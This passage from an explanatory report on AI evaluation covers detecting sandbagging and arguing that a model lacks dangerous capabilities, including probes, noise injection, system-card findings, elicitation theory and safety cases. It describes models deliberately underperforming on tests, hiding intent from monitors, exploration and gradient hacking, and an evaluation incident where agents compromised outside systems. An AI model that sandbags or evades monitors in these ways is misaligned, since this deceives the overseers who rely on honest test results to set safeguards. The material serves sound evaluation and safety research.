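Noise was much less effective here than in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found an average improvement ratio of 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't. Models that they only told to sandbag typically had a ratio of about 2. Perhaps noise disrupts obedience to an instruction more easily than it disrupts a habit trained into the weights.

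They also looked through the most active sparse autoencoder features in both sandbaggers. Some were related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an evaluator suspicious. However, on the same evaluations, the most active feature in the original Llama 3.3 70B was one for refusing unethical requests, even though that model wasn't sandbagging and had refused nothing.

The game was harder than a typical test because the red team trained its models to mislead the blue team. In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. The final game was easier in one respect, because the rules didn't let the red team train its models directly against methods that read activations.

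### Internal checks in system cards

AI developers publish reports called system cards on how they tested a new model, and some now include evidence from activations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, was Anthropic's first to use mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's researchers found that features related to being tested had become much more active during training.

Test awareness matters because a model that underperforms only on tests has to recognise them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses probes for test awareness and related sparse autoencoder features to uncover sandbagging by Llama 3.3 70B on questions about hazardous knowledge. But a model can also recognise a test and do its best, so test awareness does not by itself show sandbagging. A forum post about a smaller Llama model makes this distinction in its title,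 *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes an experiment that connects the two. The researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a real conversation. The difference between them gave a direction for test awareness:

v = h(test) − h(no test)

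The researchers then suppressed this direction while the model answered questions from LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge. If test awareness had been making the model hold back, its score should have risen. The score didn't change significantly, nor did it when they suppressed directions related to refusal. As a control, they suppressed directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

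Anthropic calls this preliminary and reports that the score gives no evidence of sandbagging. That result is weaker if the model still recognised the test. In a separate evaluation about blackmail, the researchers used an activation oracle, a system that describes activations in words, to look for test awareness that the model didn't mention. Suppressing the direction almost stopped the model from writing about being tested, but the oracle still found signs of awareness fairly often. The model may also have had this unstated awareness on LAB-Bench. The researchers couldn't suppress the direction much more strongly, because the model's outputs would have started to break down.

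They also had another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations, and it found no explicit sandbagging. Scores dropped clearly from earlier to later versions of the model on eight of about 200 tasks. Refusals and other ordinary causes explained most of these drops. The researchers didn't clearly understand two of the drops, on tasks about chemical, biological or similar weapons, but thought both were probably benign. They consider consistent sandbagging unlikely in a model that never mentions it, but write that subtle, unspoken sandbagging "could easily go undetected".

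A forum post on a later model, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, likewise objects that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. It adds that many of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that monitoring of the model's use inside the company had found no sandbagging. This is reassuring about obvious cases, but it provides little evidence about sandbagging that the model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

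### Why a clean reading doesn't show inability

If the only aim is to find the model's best score, detecting sandbagging may be unnecessary. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on correct demonstrations whether or not they suspect sandbagging. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* also notes that its interventions require access to the weights, which is already enough to fine-tune the model. Internal evidence is therefore most valuable where nobody can supply correct demonstrations, as in open-ended research.

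In such a case, a positive reading can overturn a low score. If noise or steering raises the score, and the gain holds up on new questions, the higher score is a new lower bound on what the model can do. A probe doesn't produce a score, but it can give the evaluator good reason to stop treating the low score as the model's limit and to put more work into elicitation. A false alarm wastes some of the evaluator's time.

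A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Gekhman and colleagues needed only one successful probe to show that a model had hidden knowledge, so they didn't look for the best possible one. To show that it had none, they would have had to rule out every way of reading its activations. A probe for deception may also find nothing because the model doesn't represent what it is doing as deception. Taylor and colleagues suggest that Cedar and Oak may have learned to imitate a weaker model as a reflex, without representing themselves as underperforming. A sparse autoencoder could also miss a signal that lies in its reconstruction error.

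Detectors also transfer poorly. Niyigaba and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which probe results varied from model to model and probes did poorly on types of deception they hadn't been trained on. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which the accuracy of sandbagging probes fell from 0.94 to 0.57 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance) on models that never state their intent in writing.

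To say how much a clean reading should reassure anyone, an evaluator needs the detector's success rate. Let h be the probability, before the check, that the model is sandbagging. Let d be the share of sandbaggers that the detector catches and f the share of honest models that it wrongly flags. After a clean reading, the probability of sandbagging is

h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

Suppose h and f are both 10 percent. A clean reading then lowers the probability that the model is sandbagging to about 1 percent if the detector catches 90 percent of sandbaggers, but only to about 6 percent if it catches half. In the final auditing game, probes gave a useful signal on one of two sandbaggers, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for models that sandbag by their own choice.

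Even a perfect detector of sandbagging would rule out only one explanation for a low score. A model that is not sandbagging can still fail because the prompt was poor, the budget was too small or the scaffold discarded its notes, and its activations would contain no sign of deception.

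## Turning test results into a claim that a model cannot do something

To claim that a model can't do a dangerous task, a developer has to infer from test scores what will happen after release. Fine-tuning, theorems and readings of activations can each rule out some of the ways a low score might mislead. The developer then has to judge how likely the others are, and whether the model is safe enough to release despite them.

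Josh Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by Redwood Research, divides this work into four steps. First, the developer chooses a risk metric, a number that measures the harm, such as how many backdoors (hidden ways into a system) a model puts into the company's code each month. Second, the developer builds a proxy task, a safe imitation of the harmful one, in which the model tries to insert backdoors into practice code while a monitor looks for them. The third step is elicitation, in which a red team prompts the model to attack as well as it can. Finally, the developer extrapolates from the score on the proxy task to the risk metric.

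Suppose 2 of every 1,000 attempted backdoors get past the monitor in the test, and the model will write 50,000 pieces of code a month. A model that attacked every time would then insert about 100 undetected backdoors a month. This estimate is too low if the red team missed a better attack, or if backdoors are harder to spot in real code than in the test code. Better elicitation in the test wouldn't correct the second error.

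Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building scaffolds around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model might do if real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. For example, a model might underperform whenever it recognises a test and perform at its best once deployed. Comparing a red team with the likely attackers helps only with the first estimate, so Clymer spends most of his analysis on the second.

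### The premises behind fine-tuning evidence

Prompting a helpful-only model is enough if the training that made it helpful also removed its reasons for underperforming. Clymer expects this training to remove habits that show up across many tasks. For example, if the developer includes some dangerous tasks in the training, an aversion to harm will show up there and the training will reduce it. But a model might sandbag only on the few tests that matter most, and general training would not remove that habit.

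For such cases, the developer fine-tunes the model on some dangerous tasks and tests it on others. To treat the resulting score as a ceiling on the model's ability, the developer has to assume that a model that sandbags on the test tasks also sandbags on the training tasks, that sandbagging in training lowers its reward or raises its loss, and that training removes behaviour it penalises in this way.

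Dangerous tasks are scarce, so the training tasks may not include the ones the model sandbags on. In Clymer's example, a developer randomly splits ten tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on the task that asks it to collude with another model, there is an even chance that this task is in the test set, in which case training doesn't remove the sandbagging. The model organism Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, behaved like this. Developers may also choose training tasks that differ from the test tasks to avoid teaching the skill they want to measure, but the less similar the two sets are, the easier it is for a model to sandbag on only one of them.

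Long answers cause a further problem, which Clymer credits Fabien Roger with raising. A model trained on demonstrations reads someone else's text in training but its own in the test. If it can tell the difference, it could imitate the demonstrations and still do badly when it writes alone. Developers could insert human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that it can't predict who will write the next token. They could also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them.

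Training penalises sandbagging only if someone can recognise or produce work as good as the model's best. Clymer thinks this may become generally difficult only with highly superhuman models, because a person can spend a week evaluating an action that took an agent five minutes. But even a weaker model may succeed by working differently from people. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. Training such an agent to work like a person could lower its score. Reinforcement learning could find better strategies, although some tasks have too many possible strategies to search.

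Even training that penalises sandbagging may not remove it. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so Clymer expects a model to learn it from few examples, as models learn not to refuse. But if a model sandbags on only one training task in a thousand, correcting this barely changes the average loss, so training may not remove the behaviour. Training may also fail to elicit some abilities. A model with a lasting internal memory might learn to do a job over a month by extending habits from training runs that covered only days. Developers who can't train a model over a month can't elicit that ability by training.

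To counter exploration hacking, Clymer proposes taking the choice of strategy away from the model. One model suggests what a person would try after long thought, another checks that the trained model carries it out competently, and a person steps in when the results are suspiciously poor. He is less worried for now about gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with its own training to keep its goals, because it would require very advanced abilities. Adding noise or training only parts of the model might prevent it.

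Clymer thinks developers can skip the fine-tuning if they can show that sandbagging is unlikely. A model is less likely to be sandbagging if it can't think of the strategy when asked, if its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and if it does worse on harder problems, as models usually do. He wrote that models of the time weren't capable of targeted sandbagging. That is much harder to assume now, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes from tests of instructed sandbagging that the company probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

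### What 300 failures show

Suppose the evaluator has done all this, and the model still fails in all of n independent runs. The largest success rate p that would still produce such a record at least 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails in all 300 test runs, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that it succeeds in fewer than 1 percent of runs. But at a success rate of 1 percent, someone who makes a hundred attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator needs about three million runs without a success.

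If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, the 1 percent limit applies to the average success rate over those tasks. But ten failures on a single task are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent. The limit also holds only for the setup the evaluator ran, so it doesn't cover, for example, a larger token budget.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A public model may receive billions of queries a day, far more than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from a small test what a much larger number of queries will produce. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response shows the harmful behaviour. A query that doesn't elicit the behaviour in ten attempts may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and such small probabilities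 help predict the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The researchers assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then divides −ln Q(n) by the same number. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern but also allows others.

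In an invented example, a test has 1,000 queries. One query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least one in 9 million, and one in a thousand has at least one in 3,000. Between these two points, −ln Q(n) halves from 16 to 8. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4 for one query in 10,000 (a probability of about one in 55) and 2 for one query in 100,000 (about one in 7). So even if the model gave no harmful answers during the test, the forecast is that one of the next 100,000 queries will elicit one about one time in seven.

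To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more.

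The dangerous forecasts are those that are too low, which made up 34 percent of the total, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key information. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time.

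Unlike the Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates, this method already works on commercial models. But Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble those in the test, and they didn't study what happens when the queries differ. Real attackers change their queries when a model refuses. A password lock would also defeat the method, as it defeats an estimate of average behaviour. The forecast therefore estimates the ceiling for one kind of query, over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

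### Safety margins and repeated tests

Any estimate of a model's maximum ability can be too low, so developers can set the score at which they act below the score they consider dangerous. Clymer accepts that elicitation will miss some of a model's ability, as long as this safety margin is large enough to cover what it misses. The margin also has to cover improvements in elicitation between one test and the next.

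Let T be the dangerous score and s the best score so far. Let δ be the most that anyone could add with today's methods, g the number of points that better methods add each month, and k the number of months until the next test. The developer can wait for the next test if

s + δ + g × k < T

If the dangerous score is 60, δ is 10 and g is 2 points a month, a developer who tests every three months has to act when the model scores 44. Monthly tests would raise that threshold to 48. Regular retesting works only while the developer can still withdraw the model or add safeguards. With open weights, k has to cover the whole time people will use the model, so the developer needs a much larger margin or a good reason to think g will fall to zero.

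Nobody knows δ and g exactly, but past errors can help developers estimate them. For example, a developer could multiply each of Jones and colleagues' forecasts by ten. With that adjustment, at most 14 percent of the forecasts in the test with 900 queries would have been too low.

A margin that is adequate for one model may be too small for its successor. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a set of capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If the dangerous score had been 60 percent, GPT-5 would have been 33 points below it and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, three months later, 16 points above it.

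Careful elicitation can be unnecessary when a model scores far below a dangerous level. METR has drafted a safety framework for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. A model meets the framework's "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" if it scores substantially lower than human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on benchmarks that are cheap to run. Such a company can use a rough test because the elicitation gap would have to be enormous for the model to be dangerous.

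### A published cyber inability argument

Developers can set out the whole chain of reasoning in a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers in such industries maintain them from the start of development until they take the system out of service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes one type, the inability argument, in which developers argue that a system is acceptably safe because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

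*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into parts that are each specific enough to test.

One approach is to separate conventional attacks from new kinds that nobody can list in advance. For the new kinds, the developer relies on monitoring after release and on being able to take the model offline. For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target, and tests whether the model can help with the easiest ones. If it can't, it probably can't help with harder ones either.

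In the main example, a technical person with no security training looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. To set the threshold, evaluators measure how well people at each level do on the same exercises with only internet search.

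A score below the threshold supports the claim only if it isn't misleadingly low. Goemans and colleagues consider two reasons why it might be: insufficient effort by the evaluators, which they call prosaic underelicitation, and sandbagging. They recommend addressing insufficient effort with repeated rounds of better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until further work yields little, along with an independent review of the records. They rely mainly on supervised fine-tuning to address sandbagging. They assume, without offering evidence, that there is no other important reason for a misleadingly low score.

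Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to pick tasks on which the model does badly. People who find better elicitation methods may keep them secret, and a government may have better training data than the evaluator. They suggest conservative thresholds as a defence against the last two defeaters.

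In the argument, each claim is either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions assign probabilities. If a case needs eight claims and each has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 66 percent if the claims are independent, and could be as low as 60 percent if they are not.

Two of their judgements are now out of date. They thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of strategic sandbagging, and they described threats from models acting on their own as speculative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to an incident in which agents taking a cyber evaluation compromised another company's systems. A current version would need a separate branch for what a model might do without a malicious user.

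### Where circuit evidence could enter

Goemans and colleagues list mathematical proofs among the kinds of evidence a developer may use, so their template already allows for a proved upper bound on what a model can do. The table shows where evidence about a model's internals could support the argument now and what that evidence would have to establish to settle each claim.

| Claim | Possible use now | Needed to settle the claim |
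|---|---|---|
| The proxy tasks represent real attacks | Check whether the model uses the same mechanism in both | An account of how the model handles every relevant target |
| The evaluators tried hard enough | Suggest better methods, as the work on back-patching did | A limit on what any permitted method could add |
| The model isn't sandbagging | Find signs of sandbagging, or raise the score with noise | A detector with a known, high success rate on natural sandbagging |
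| There is no other reason for a low score | Very little | A limit on the unexplained remainder over all of E |

Most current uses of interpretability can only weaken an inability argument, because finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding something. A ceiling from best-case ablation would be much stronger evidence. If it covered all the prompts, tools and training in E, it would replace the entire elicitation part of the argument, because it would hold whether or not the evaluators had found the best method. Nobody can yet calculate a useful ceiling for a large language model. Even with one, the developer would still need the rest of the argument. For example, a proof that a model can't solve more than 30 percent of a set of exercises wouldn't show that the exercises are a good guide to attacks on a power station.

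### Rules for developers

Companies already make decisions that depend on such arguments, usually without a formal safety case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company's tests should approximate everything an attacker could get from the model. Evaluators therefore use the best available scaffolds, the most powerful settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also consider fine-tuning. OpenAI still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

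The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound. OpenAI handles the problem by setting "indicative thresholds" in advance. If a model stays below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability or ask for a more thorough investigation. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored.

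GPT-6 Astra refuses to answer some of the questions in its biology tests, so OpenAI also calculates a conservative estimate that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
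| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment matters most on the test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that experts rarely write down. It adds the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions and raises Astra's score from well below the threshold to above it. With three of the four adjusted scores over their thresholds, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as having High capability in biology, as a precaution. The adjusted score is an upper bound only with respect to refusals, because wrong answers still count as wrong even if a better prompt would have produced the right ones.

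Anthropic has relied on comparisons between models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, concludes that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. If s is a model's measured score and δ its elicitation gap, the true difference between a new model and an old one is

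C_new − C_old = (s_new − s_old) + (δ_new − δ_old)

If the tests miss the same amount of ability in both models, the errors cancel in the comparison, and the developer doesn't need an upper bound on either model's ability. But McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that tests with small token budgets underestimate newer models more than older ones. In that case, the comparison makes the new model look safer than it is.

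External standards for evaluations also concentrate on how evaluators work. METR (2025) offers companies a template for a safety and security framework, and derived an older version from the third draft of the European Union's Code of Practice. The template's standards for evaluations cover the team's qualifications, the resources available, the choice of tests and how rigorously the team runs them. An inspector can check all of these, but can't tell from a score whether it is the model's limit. Meeting every standard would make a company less likely to miss an ability through carelessness, though it could still miss one.

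### Acting when nobody can rule a capability out

A developer can also avoid needing a ceiling on a model's abilities by deciding in advance what to do without one. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. In August 2026, it applied similar reasoning to the next level, Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

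OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out this level. OpenAI tightened restrictions on network access and tools, strengthened protection of the weights, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements.

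To take these steps, OpenAI needed to establish a high floor for Astra's capabilities and admit its uncertainty. If it had waited for proof that Astra was Critical, a large elicitation gap would have left the model with weaker safeguards for longer. Because OpenAI acted early, some of the delay and restrictions may turn out to be unnecessary.

On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, a finding that requires only a lower bound on what the model can do. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

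Decisions are harder when a model scores low. OpenAI also tested whether Astra had reached Critical in biology, using four tests of biological prediction. Astra missed all four thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI was inferring inability from low scores, so its own warning about lower bounds applies. It set the thresholds with advice from experts and describes three of the four as difficult to set. On one test, which asks which variants of a virus shell will assemble successfully, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, so an elicitation method that raised the score by 14 percent would cross it.
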